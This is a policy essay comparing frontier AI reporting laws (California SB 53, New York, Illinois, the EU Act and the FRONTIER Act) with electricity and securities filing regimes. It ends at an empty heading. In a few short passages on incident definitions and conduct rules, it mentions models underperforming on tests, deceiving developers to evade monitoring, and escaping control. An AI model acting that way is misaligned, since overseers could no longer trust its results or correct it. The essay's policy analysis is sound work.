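# Mandatory reporting and enforcement for frontier AI developers

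## What a reporting and enforcement regime consists of

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) puts their number at roughly five. Until recently, these companies chose for themselves what to tell governments about their models. Since January 2026, California has required them to report serious incidents and to publish how they manage severe risks. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, the European Union has its own regime, and bills are pending in Congress.

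The usual legal test for a frontier model is how much computing power was used to train it. In the American texts, a "foundation model" is one trained on broad data, general in its output and adaptable to many tasks. It becomes a frontier model if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations, each a single piece of arithmetic such as an addition. Ten thousand chips, each performing a thousand trillion operations a second without pause, would take about 116 days to reach that threshold. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total, so splitting the work into stages does not keep a model under the threshold.

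Outsiders can see how a released model responds, but not what tests the company ran before release, what its staff do with unreleased models, or whether someone has copied the weights (the numerical parameters, produced by training, that make up the model). Academics can test a public model, but its safeguards may hide what the underlying system can do, and nobody outside the company can test a model used only internally.

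Governments have so far gained most of their access to AI models through voluntary agreements. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models, has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to examine their models before release, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison of state and international rules by the Washington think tank CSIS. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. The White House then considered reviewing such models before release, but the framework it issued in June was voluntary, according to CSIS.

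California's legislature explained why it went beyond voluntary reporting in the opening findings of SB 53, which are reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). The major developers already published safety frameworks, which are written accounts of how a company assesses and limits severe risks from its models, as an industry practice. But not all of them reported consistently or fully enough, so the legislature concluded that reporting had to be "mandatory, standardized, and objective". New York's legislature adopted nearly the same words. This conclusion is better read as a political judgment than as a measurement, because neither text includes a count of missing or misleading reports.

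The American texts define the harms in question narrowly, as catastrophic risks. These are foreseeable and material risks that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Harm to one patient from a chatbot's bad medical advice falls outside the definition. The European regime covers a wider range of harms, including rights violations and environmental harm.

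### The four parts

A filing is a document that the law requires a company to publish or give to a regulator, in a set form and by a set date or after a set event. California requires both scheduled and event-triggered filings. A large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it sets, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its own models. A developer that discovers a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control over a model that injures someone, must report it within 15 days. An agency can easily notice a missing scheduled filing but not a missing incident report, because the company decides whether an event meets the definition. If the agency receives no reports, it cannot tell whether there were no incidents or the company concealed them.

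A periodic review checks on a fixed schedule whether a company still meets the conditions under which it operates. California requires only that a large developer review its own safety framework once a year and update it "as appropriate". In Illinois, an independent auditor must also check each large developer's compliance every year from 2028 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). A company can't lose its permission to operate over a poor review in either state, because neither grants that permission on the basis of a safety review. The nearest thing to a permit is a disclosure statement. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a large developer may not develop or deploy a frontier model in the state without a current statement, which it must renew at least every two years. The engrossed version of the Illinois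 General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* imposes the same restriction from January 2027, with renewal at least once a year. In both New York and Illinois, the statement covers ownership, addresses and contacts, but not safety.

Conduct rules forbid a kind of behaviour, regardless of the paperwork around it. SB 53 bars a developer from making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, but exempts statements that were both reasonable and made in good faith. An anti-manipulation rule is broader. It generally prohibits deceptive conduct that distorts a regulated process, and an agency enforces it case by case. In markets, a familiar example is a trader who places large orders he means to cancel, so that others misread demand and the price moves, even if he never says anything false. The nearest equivalent in AI might be a developer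 that tunes a model to do badly on an assessor's tests, so that the results understate what the model can do.

None of the three state laws contains a general rule of that sort, but they do require developers to report some deception by models. A developer must report a critical safety incident if its model deceives it to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

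Scienter is the legal term for the state of mind, usually intent or recklessness, that an enforcer must prove in cases of fraud and most kinds of manipulation. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require it by forbidding a developer to "knowingly" make an inaccurate statement in the report that accompanies a new model. California's clause has no such word, so a sincere but careless misstatement could breach it without breaching the federal ban.

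The last part is an enforcer, an office that can bring a case and ask for a penalty. This is usually a civil penalty, a sum that a company must pay the government for breaking a rule, without any criminal conviction. In California, only the Attorney General can sue for one, up to $1 million per violation, and a different office receives and reads the filings, including incident reports. Under New York's act, a dedicated office within the Department of Financial Services reads the filings, and the Attorney General also sues over incident reports and safety frameworks.

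### Whom the laws cover, and from when

Four of the five texts in the table are law. Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect in January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives its effective date. Illinois enacted its law in July 2026. The EU enacted its AI Act in 2024, and the compute figure and dates below come from the regulation itself.

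Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act bill with four colleagues as H.R. 9925 on July 23, 2026, and it went to committee the same day (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The table gives that original version. Trahan has since put forward a revised version, and neither had become law by December 4, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) from the news outlet Transformer.

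| Law or bill | Who it covers | Date of effect | Status, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; "large" above $500 million annual revenue | January 1, 2026 | Law, in effect |
| New York RAISE Act | Same thresholds as California | January 1, 2027 | Law, not yet in effect |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same thresholds as California | January 1, 2027; safety framework and audit from January 1, 2028 | Law, not yet in effect |
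| EU AI Act | Heaviest duties for general-purpose models above 10²⁵ operations, or that the European Commission designates; no revenue test | August 2, 2025 for general-purpose models; Commission fines from August 2, 2026 | Law, in effect |
| FRONTIER Act (original) | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; "large" above $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion AI spending over 36 months; "very large" above $5 billion and at least $10 billion | Main duties one year after enactment, or 90 days after a developer qualifies if later | Bill, in committee |

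The revenue threshold determines which developers can be penalized. In the three states, every developer of a frontier model must publish a basic report when it releases the model, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the penalty clauses in SB 53, the RAISE Act and the engrossed text from the Illinois General Assembly name only large developers. A young company that trains an enormous model on investors' money before it earns $500 million a year therefore has these duties but faces no fine under these statutes for breaking them.

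Obernolte and Trahan's bill narrows that gap by counting what a company spends. A developer with $60 million in revenue and $1.5 billion in AI spending over three years would be "large" under the bill but not under the state laws. A laboratory with plenty of capital and no product to sell would still not count as "large", but it could be fined up to $1 million for each day of a violation, because the bill applies that penalty to every frontier developer.

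A different weakness of compute thresholds is that they become outdated. As chips get cheaper, more companies cross a fixed threshold, including some whose models are by then nowhere near the frontier. As training methods improve, a capable model may need less computing and stay below it. To address this, SB 53 has the state's Department of Technology recommend changes to the definitions each year, starting by January 1, 2027, but leaves the changes to the legislature. The FRONTIER Act would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce change the thresholds by regulation, but only upwards, so the Under Secretary could not use this power to cover a dangerous model trained with too little computing to meet the threshold.

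It is hard to write a rule that covers capable models that are cheap to train and also lets companies predict whether it will apply to them. The European rules let officials designate a smaller model directly, which covers such models but is somewhat less predictable. SB 53, by contrast, requires the Department of Technology to consider whether a company can determine before training begins that the law will apply to it.

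### Four positions

There is less disagreement over what frontier AI developers should disclose than over how to ensure that the disclosures are accurate and that developers act on them. CSIS compared nine frameworks, including a proposal from Anthropic and a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed in Seoul in 2024, and found that all of them called for a published safety framework, risk assessment and risk mitigation.

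Some people think developers should publish their safety frameworks and report incidents, and that public prosecutors should sue those that mislead or stay silent. The three states have enacted something close to this. Others want a public regulator that examines each frontier model and can refuse its release. A third group would leave that judgment to government-licensed private assessors, known as independent verification organizations, or to an industry-funded body that writes and enforces rules under a public agency's supervision. A fourth group would add few AI-specific rules and rely on existing liability law, expecting developers to take care because courts can make them pay for harm.

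Real proposals mix these positions. The original FRONTIER Act has published frameworks and licensed assessors, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) also describes emergency orders that would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. But the positions differ on some questions, and most designs have to adopt one answer or the other.

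Supporters of a regulator think someone should be able to stop a release before harm occurs, but a regulator would be hard to staff. Commenting on a blueprint for such a check, the Institute for Security and Technology observes that it would constrain developers only as far as CAISI has the capacity to keep up with every frontier release.

Proposals differ on who should assess frontier models. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) describes independent verification as a middle ground between companies assessing themselves and government reviewing them. Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, an organisation that favours independent verification. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, he argues that the technology is hard to measure and changes too fast for fixed rules, so competing verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes will do better. The Institute for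 Security and Technology is less sure, and suggests that with only about five developers to assess, government assessors could be both faster and more independent than a private industry built from scratch.

New York's act and the engrossed Illinois text both bar private lawsuits brought under them but leave other law untouched. Those who favour liability would rely mainly on that other law, but it is far from settled how a court should apply it to a severe AI accident.

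Some disputes arise under all four positions. One is how much a company should file, how often, and how anyone could verify its filings. Another is whether a ban on deception needs proof of intent when the deception may come from a model. A third is how large a penalty must be to matter to a large developer. For a company at the $500 million annual revenue threshold, California's maximum penalty for one violation equals about 18 hours of revenue.

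## How electricity and securities regulators use filings and reviews

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees wholesale electricity sales, meaning sales to utilities and other resellers, in most of the United States. The Federal Power Act requires every wholesale rate to be "just and reasonable" and on file for public inspection. FERC used to base rates on the cost of providing the power plus a fair return. In 1988 it began to consider requests from sellers to negotiate their own prices, and it now grants qualifying sellers permission to do so, called market-based rate authority.

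An electricity seller gets FERC's permission to charge market rates by showing that it can't push up prices. To keep the permission, it must report its sales, tell FERC about changes to its business and, if it is large, repeat the original demonstration every three years. This system has the filings, periodic reviews and conduct rules that designers of AI regulation want, and FERC can revoke a seller's permission. It still failed badly in California in 2000 and 2001, and a federal court later explained why.

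### Permission to charge market prices

FERC's *Refinements to Policies and Procedures for Market-Based Rates for Wholesale Sales* (2015) sets out four points on which an applicant must satisfy the agency. The applicant must lack market power in both generation and transmission, or have adequately limited it. Market power here means the ability to move prices significantly and for a sustained period by withholding supply and shutting out competitors. FERC also considers whether the applicant can keep competitors out in other ways, and whether there is evidence of abusive dealing with its sister companies.

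FERC uses two screens for generation. Both are based on uncommitted capacity, which is roughly what a seller has left after it serves its own customers, honours its long-term contracts and sets aside reserves. The pivotal supplier screen tests whether the market could meet demand at the annual peak without the seller. The market share screen measures the seller's share of all uncommitted capacity in each season, with a threshold of 20 percent.

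FERC's sample worksheet in *18 CFR 35 Subpart H* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2013) shows why the screens don't depend on a utility's total size. A hypothetical utility owns 19,500 megawatts of power plants in an area where everyone else together owns 8,000. After long-term purchases and sales, it has 19,000 megawatts. It needs 16,500 of those for its own customers and 2,160 for reserves, which leaves 340 that it could sell or withhold. The whole area, including imports, has 9,840 megawatts uncommitted, and wholesale buyers need 1,500 at the peak, which leaves a surplus of 8,340 (Code of Federal Regulations, 2008). The utility passes because its 340 megawatts are less than the surplus, so buyers could meet their needs without it.

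The same utility might fail the market share screen. Suppose mild spring weather leaves it with 3,000 of the area's 12,000 megawatts of uncommitted capacity. Its share is then 25 percent, which is over the threshold, even though buyers could still do without it. FERC's *Horizontal Market Power*, a guide for sellers, explains that the two screens together cover peak and off-peak periods, and sellers acting alone or in coordination with others.

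A seller that passes both screens is presumed to lack market power, though its opponents may rebut that presumption with other evidence. A seller that fails either screen is presumed to have market power. It can try to rebut this with a delivered price test, a more detailed model of which competitors could get power into the area at no more than 5 percent above the market price. If it doesn't succeed, it can still sell in that market, but by default it must charge prices based on its costs. For sales of a week or less, for example, the price is the extra cost of producing the power plus 10 percent.

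The paperwork is cheap by the industry's standards. FERC estimated in the Federal Register (2026) that it receives about 350 new market power analyses a year, each taking a seller 135 hours and costing about $13,000.

### What a seller must keep filing

Every seller with market-based rates must file an electric quarterly report with the terms of its contracts and details of each sale, including the buyer, date, place of delivery, quantity and price. The reports are due about a month after the quarter ends, according to FERC's *Electric Quarterly Reports (EQR)*. Some 3,672 companies file them, and each report takes about 18 hours to prepare, according to another FERC notice in the Federal Register (2026). The reports cost the industry about $27 million a year.

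FERC created the Electric Quarterly Report in 2002 and still adjusts it. In March 2026, it adopted a new electronic format and extended the filing deadline to four months (*Filing Process and Data Collection for the Electric Quarterly Report*, 2026). The longer deadline will apply only once the new filing system is running, and FERC (2026) had set no date for that by early November.

A seller must also report each quarter any change in the facts FERC relied on when it granted permission. Examples include buying another 100 megawatts of generating capacity in one market and joining a corporate group that owns transmission lines. eCFR's *Wholesale Sales of Electric Energy, Capacity and Ancillary Services at Market-Based Rates* (2026) also requires monthly updates to an ownership database.

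Larger sellers must submit a new market power analysis every three years. Broadly, these are companies with more than 500 megawatts of generation in a region, or with ties to transmission lines or a local monopoly utility there. FERC expects about 142 of these analyses a year. It can also demand one from a seller of any size at any time. A seller that misses a deadline breaches its tariff, the document on file with FERC that sets the terms on which it may sell.

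Since 2019, FERC has let many sellers skip the market-power screens if they sell in organised regional markets, where FERC-approved monitors watch the bidding and can limit prices. It made this change over the objections of AAI, APPA, and NRECA (2019), an antitrust institute and two associations of public and cooperative utilities, which said the analyses gave the Commission and the public valuable information about market power. FERC's decision makes most sense if continuous monitoring guards against market power better than a review every three years. No outside body monitors a frontier AI developer's daily work in this way, so a periodic review would have to catch much more.

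All of these filings depend on section 35.41(b) of FERC's rules. It requires a seller to give accurate and factual information, and not to mislead or omit anything material, in any communication with FERC, the market monitors, the grid operators or the transmission companies that FERC regulates. A seller has a defence if it "exercises due diligence to prevent such occurrences".

Under this wording, FERC doesn't have to prove that anyone meant to deceive. A company breaks the rule if it sends a grid operator the wrong figures for a plant outage because nobody checked them, but a company that makes the same mistake despite sensible checks has a defence. The next paragraph of the rules, on reporting to publishers of price indices, forbids a seller to "knowingly" submit false information, so FERC evidently left that word out here on purpose.

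California's SB 53 covers only statements about catastrophic risk and has a good-faith exemption. FERC's rule covers even a routine email to a grid operator, and it focuses on whether the company had a working system for catching errors rather than on what an employee believed. That focus seems better suited to companies whose reports increasingly draw on software output.

### California, 2000 to 2001

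California opened its wholesale electricity market in 1998, and FERC allowed utilities and power companies to sell there at market prices. In June 2000 prices rose sharply. By early 2001 the state had rolling blackouts, its largest utility had filed for bankruptcy and the governor had declared an emergency. A state agency spent about $10 billion on power by October 2001. Phenomenal World's *Governing the Grid* (2026), an essay that favours public ownership and planning, estimates the total damage at $40 billion to $50 billion. Enron and other traders had gamed the market, and the reporting system had also failed.

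Sellers were supposed to give FERC the details of each transaction every quarter. Williams, Dynegy, Mirant and Reliant, all major sellers, instead sent aggregated figures for the last quarter of 2000 and every quarter of 2001. FERC could not tell from these totals who had sold what to whom, or at what price. In 2002, responding to a complaint from California's attorney general, FERC acknowledged the problem but treated it as a "compliance issue" that the companies could fix by refiling. California wanted refunds and argued that FERC's approach had cost its consumers as much as $2.8 billion.

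The case reached the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, where Judge Thomas wrote the opinion in *State of California, Ex Rel. Bill Lockyer v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2004). California's broadest argument was that market-based rates were illegal altogether, because the Federal Power Act requires rates to be on file and a negotiated price isn't. The Supreme Court had already stopped the federal telephone and trucking regulators from waiving similar requirements, even where competition was strong.

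The Ninth Circuit rejected the argument, but its holding that negotiated rates were lawful depended on two parts of FERC's system. FERC first found that each seller lacked market power, and then required reports that let it check whether competition was really setting the price. The other two regulators had relied on competition alone.

FERC could not then treat the reports as a formality. If they were an integral part of a seller's permission to charge market prices, a seller that failed to file them properly had broken the terms of that permission. Otherwise, the only serious check was FERC's original finding about the seller, which might have little to do with conditions a few years later. In the court's view, when companies ignored the reporting rules so thoroughly, there was in practice no rate on file. FERC therefore had the power to order refunds, but the judges let it decide whether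 to do so.

Settling what the sellers owed took many years. FERC took the case up again in its *Order on Remand* (2008), but the Ninth Circuit found in *People of State of Cal. v. FERC* (2015) that the way FERC ran the new proceedings contradicted the 2004 ruling. FERC had looked for sellers with an excessive share of the market, and Thomas wrote, in a passage quoted by Courthouse News, that this undercut the separate purpose of transaction reports. In its *Order on Initial Decision* (2021), two decades after the blackouts, FERC was still ruling on whether particular reporting failures had led to unjust prices.

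The court in *Lockyer* interpreted one statute, and no court has to apply its reasoning to AI, but that reasoning is useful to anyone drafting a law that relies on filings. Legislators can make filing a condition of doing business, so that a company that files badly risks losing its permission to operate and its revenue, or they can make it a separate duty, so that the company faces a fine. All three state AI laws make safety reports a separate duty.

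The form of a report matters as much as the duty to send it. FERC had itself described transaction-by-transaction data as the "minimum needed for market monitoring purposes", and totals hid that detail. The summaries that SB 53 requires could similarly hide a single alarming test result, unless the state can also ask for the underlying results.

Regulators also have to read the reports they require. Four large companies filed theirs in the wrong format for five quarters during the worst electricity crisis in the state's history. The regulator could have noticed the problem by checking the first batch for individual sales, since it listed none.

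### Company accounts and the people who sign them

Securities law also relies on filings, but they are mainly for investors. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has long required companies with publicly traded shares to file an audited annual report and shorter quarterly reports. Companies must also report certain important events, such as a bankruptcy or the departure of a chief executive, generally within four business days. Since late 2023, these events have included material cyberattacks. For a cyberattack, the four days run from when the company decides that the attack is material, which it must do without unreasonable delay so that it cannot postpone the report by putting off the decision.

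Congress strengthened this system after Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom collapsed amid accounting fraud. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the chief executive and chief financial officer must certify each annual and quarterly report. They state that they have read it and that, as far as they know, it contains no material falsehood or misleading omission. They also confirm that they are responsible for the company's internal controls, have recently evaluated them, and have told the auditors about any serious weaknesses. An officer who knowingly certifies a report that doesn't meet the requirements faces up to 10 years in prison, or up to 20 if the violation is wilful.

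Executives must vouch for the system of controls that brings bad news to them, as well as for what they know, which makes it harder for them to plead ignorance. If they only had to vouch for what they knew, they would be safest knowing little. FERC requires less. Under eCFR's *Application* (2026), whoever signs a rate filing certifies that it is true to the best of their knowledge, but any authorised employee or agent can sign.

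Sarbanes-Oxley also dealt with unread filings. SEC staff had not reviewed any of Enron's annual reports after the one for 1997. The act requires the SEC to review every listed company's disclosures at least once every three years. This duty falls on the regulator, whereas FERC's three-yearly review begins with a duty on the company.

| | Electricity seller with market-based rates | Company with listed shares | Large frontier developer under California law |
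|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled filing | Contracts and individual sales, each quarter | Annual and quarterly accounts | Summary of risk assessments of internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule |
| Filing after an event | Changes in ownership or capacity, by the next quarterly deadline | Listed events, generally within four business days | Critical safety incidents, within 15 days |
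| Regular review by the regulator | Every three years for larger sellers | At least every three years | None |
| Who vouches for the filing | Any authorised signer | Chief executive and chief financial officer | No named officer |
| Permission at stake | Right to negotiate prices | Registration of its shares | None |

Officer certification would be the easiest of these features to copy. A chief executive could certify that the company's published safety framework accurately describes its practices, and that test results and incident reports reach the people who decide on releases. Neither statement requires anyone to agree on how dangerous a model is.

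Securities law is less helpful on what to disclose. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important, and investors care mainly about the value of their shares. A small chance of a disaster that would mostly harm other people might matter little to them. Investors also have money at stake, so they pay analysts to read filings and sue when filings mislead them. The general public has no comparable reason to study a safety framework.

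### How far the comparison with electricity holds

Frontier developers, like electricity sellers, know far more about their operations than any outsider does, and a regulator's view of them can quickly become outdated. FERC found that its California sellers lacked market power, then found in November 2000 that the market gave sellers the opportunity to exercise it when supplies were tight. A pre-release assessment of an AI model could also become outdated as users connect the model to new tools or find ways around its safeguards. That is an argument for borrowing the change-in-status report, which would require a developer to notify the regulator whenever the facts behind an assessment changed.

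The biggest difference between regulating electricity and regulating frontier AI is that electricity has standard measures. A megawatt-hour is the same in every filing and every year, and a price is a single number, so FERC can ask thousands of companies to fill in one form and compare the answers. A 20 percent threshold for market share is somewhat arbitrary, but everyone can calculate the share. The risk from an AI model has no standard unit. Two companies may test for the same danger with different questions, tools and amounts of effort, and a test that separates dangerous models from harmless ones this year may not do so next year.

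Electricity sales also leave records that the seller does not control. Every sale has a buyer, and in the organised markets the grid operator keeps its own data. FERC's 2026 rule will require these operators to give sellers transaction reports to use in preparing their quarterly reports. By contrast, when an AI developer tests an unreleased model on its own computers, there may be no second party with a record of the result. A regulator could create an independent record by placing its own staff or an outside assessor in the testing process.

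A failure of AI reporting might also go unnoticed. Rising prices showed Californians in the summer of 2000 that something had gone wrong, and the missing data obscured only the cause. There is no comparable public signal when a developer's unreleased model becomes more dangerous. The court's remedy for bad reporting was the possibility that sellers would refund overcharges years later. No such remedy could undo a catastrophe that kills 50 people, so reports about AI would have to prompt action sooner.

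When FERC withdraws a seller's permission to charge market-based rates, the seller goes back to cost-based rates and its plants keep running. FERC can thus impose a serious penalty without interrupting the electricity supply. If the only sanction against an AI developer were to shut down a model that millions of people relied on, officials might hesitate to use it. The state laws have no milder fallback, such as limiting the company to its earlier models or requiring outside testing before each release.

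With about five frontier developers to oversee, an AI regulator could read every filing in full and question the people who wrote it. FERC could hardly do that with more than 14,000 quarterly reports a year. But an odd figure is easier to spot among thousands of similar ones, and five very different companies provide little basis for comparison.

### Treating AI developers as public utilities

People who talk about regulating AI "like a utility" are partly referring to an arrangement that predates market-based rates. Phenomenal World describes the traditional bargain, in which a private utility gets the exclusive right to serve an area and must serve every customer there on approved terms. A state commission sets what it can charge, and the utility's profit is a permitted return on the value of its physical assets.

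For AI, a duty to serve would limit a developer's freedom to favour some customers or cut others off, and approved rates would stop it from exploiting a monopoly. These are reasonable aims if one company comes to control something that everyone needs, but they address fairness and price more than catastrophic risk. These rules could also make safety harder. Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from most customers because of what the model could do, and a strict duty to serve might have forbidden that.

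The economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson argued in 1962 that rate regulation, by tying a company's profit to its assets, leads it to prefer expensive equipment to cheaper solutions. Phenomenal World notes that researchers still dispute how much this effect contributes to the high price of power from private utilities. Applying the same formula to an AI company would reward it for building more data centres, even if the regulator was worried about its models.

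The bargain also assumes a monopoly, which makes sense for the power lines in a street but much less clearly for frontier AI development. But a commission that sets rates has to examine a utility's spending in detail, and similar information about a developer's spending on chips and training runs would help a regulator notice a large model that the company had not reported. A legislature could require developers to disclose this spending without setting any prices.

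## The case for public disclosure backed by prosecutors

Nobody yet knows which safety measures would stop a frontier model from causing a catastrophe. If legislators wrote detailed safety rules now, they would probably get many of them wrong, and companies might still be following those rules years after researchers had learned better. Supporters of public disclosure therefore want the law to make each developer write its own rules, publish them, follow them and report what goes wrong. Prosecutors would bring cases against developers that lie or break their own rules.

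California took this approach after Governor Newsom vetoed a more ambitious bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) reports that the bill's critics had objected to new liability for harm from AI, a duty to build a shutdown capability into models, and a duty on cloud companies to identify their customers. The same month as the veto, Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment, for advice on what to do instead.

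*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends a "trust but verify" approach and endorses no particular bill. It argues that the science of testing AI is still immature, so policy should help produce the evidence that later rules will need. Companies hold most of the information, and the report argues that they should have to publish more of it. It also argues that outsiders need ways to check what companies publish, such as independent evaluations, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting harm after a model's release.

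*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes the problem as an evidence dilemma. Officials who act too soon may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting may leave the public exposed to serious risks. A disclosure law eases the dilemma because it commits the state to very little. Officials will have a record of what companies tested and found if the risks turn out to be large, and companies will have done some extra paperwork if the risks turn out to be small.

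This argument appeals to people usually wary of regulation. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), an American Enterprise Institute comparison of the California, New York and Illinois laws, John Bailey calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* presents SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for future regulation without halting the technology's development.

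Some of the people who developed the approach now work for organisations it affects. Cuéllar has joined Anthropic, and Michael Chen, who co-wrote the Carnegie report with him, has joined the California office that receives developers' filings. These moves don't discredit their reasoning, but they are relevant because the approach leaves so much to the companies.

### What SB 53 requires

The central duty in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies only to large developers, which must write, publish and comply with a safety framework covering ten subjects. The framework must describe how the company decides whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does about that risk, and how it reviews its decisions and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively internally. Other subjects include the use of outside assessors, the security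 of unreleased model weights and the danger that a model used internally will get around the company's oversight.

The words "comply with" turn a company's promises into legal duties. Suppose a company's framework says that outside biologists will test every new model before release. If the company skips the test for one model, the Attorney General can sue, even though no statute requires such testing. The company can change the promise, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

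When a developer releases a new frontier model, or a substantially modified one, it must publish a transparency report. Smaller developers need to provide only basic details, such as the release date, the languages the model supports, its intended uses and a way to contact the company. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, how far outside evaluators took part and what else it did to follow its framework. It can include the report in the system card, the technical document that many companies already publish with a new model.

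Developers may black out parts of these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. They must also keep the full text for five years, so an investigator who later doubts a redaction can ask for the original.

A company may use a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. SB 53 therefore requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from internal use. These summaries are confidential, and the office must limit access to staff with a specific need to know. The public can't use them to judge a developer, so this part of the law depends entirely on what officials do with them.

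Developers of every size must report critical safety incidents to the same office. The statute lists four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or theft or alteration of them, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring.

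Developers ordinarily have 15 days after discovering an incident to report it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Members of the public can report incidents too. From January 2027, the office must send the legislature and governor an annual summary that doesn't identify the companies.

These definitions leave out some events that most people would expect a safety law to cover. If a foreign intelligence service copied a frontier model's weights and nobody got hurt, the theft would not by itself be a critical safety incident. A legislature that wants early warnings would do better to require a report of the theft, because a warning that comes after the stolen model has injured someone is too late.

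The ban on materially false or misleading statements covers statements about catastrophic risk and about how a developer manages it. A large developer must also tell the truth about whether it is following its framework. If a company skips some of its promised tests and its chief executive tells reporters that it completed them all, the company could be in breach twice, once for skipping the tests and once for the claim. The good-faith exemption applies to all of these statements.

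Prosecutors can't see inside a company, so they need insiders to tell them when its public account is wrong. SB 53 forbids a developer to silence or punish a "covered employee" who reports a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The employee can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible manager. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports, give each person who uses it monthly updates, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. The developer doesn't have to share a report with an officer or director accused in it.

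If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the report contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have acted the same way anyway. But these protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who came across falsified test results would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

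### Regulating the company rather than the model

Most of these duties concern how a company behaves as a whole. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the fullest argument for designing duties this way. Dean Ball later advised the White House on AI and now works at OpenAI, and Ketan Ramakrishnan teaches law at Yale.

Ball and Ramakrishnan think a frontier developer is more like a bank than a drug company, because it keeps changing its models and connecting them to other systems. Once a drug company has made and shipped a batch of pills, it can do very little to make them more dangerous, so it makes sense to regulate each drug. A bank's processes can fail at any time and make a safe product risky overnight, so regulators watch the bank itself.

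Some risks don't come from any single model. A company might guard a powerful training method so badly that a foreign government steals it and builds its own models. Or it might have a highly capable agent with no dangerous knowledge of biology and a much weaker model with that knowledge. Each might pass a safety test alone, but together they could help someone make a weapon. A rule about the company's security and internal procedures could cover both cases.

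Ball and Ramakrishnan also think that training compute is a poor way to decide whom to regulate. In September 2024, the month of the SB 1047 veto, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding. It almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Compute is also hard to measure. It isn't obvious whether to count the compute used when one model writes training data for another, or how to count a training run that fails halfway and restarts.

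Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest covering any company that spends, or plans to spend, more than $1 billion in a year on research and development of advanced general-purpose AI. The figure is an illustration. A law that applied only to models that show dangerous behaviour would give developers a reason not to look for it.

A company might try to stay under the limit by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. The law already has ways to treat related companies as one, and with so few frontier developers the trick would be easy to spot. SB 53 counts affiliates' revenue to prevent similar evasion. A more serious problem would arise if dangerous capabilities spread to cheap models made by companies far behind the frontier. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede they have no very good answer to that, although they think the leading companies would still need separate oversight.

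This argument concerns whom to regulate, and it is compatible with rules as light as disclosure or as heavy as those for nuclear power plants. Supporters of disclosure can still use its reporting schedule. Reporting at each release requires someone to decide what counts as a new model, which is difficult when a company adjusts its models constantly. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead have developers disclose at regular intervals whether they have found major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in any of their systems, with an extra report before big decisions.

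SB 53 identifies developers by the compute used to train their models and applies most duties to the whole company, but it requires a transparency report only for a "new" or "substantially modified" model. A large developer must explain in its own framework how it decides that a modification is substantial. A company that changed its model in many small steps could therefore set the threshold high enough that no single step required a report.

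### What New York and Illinois changed

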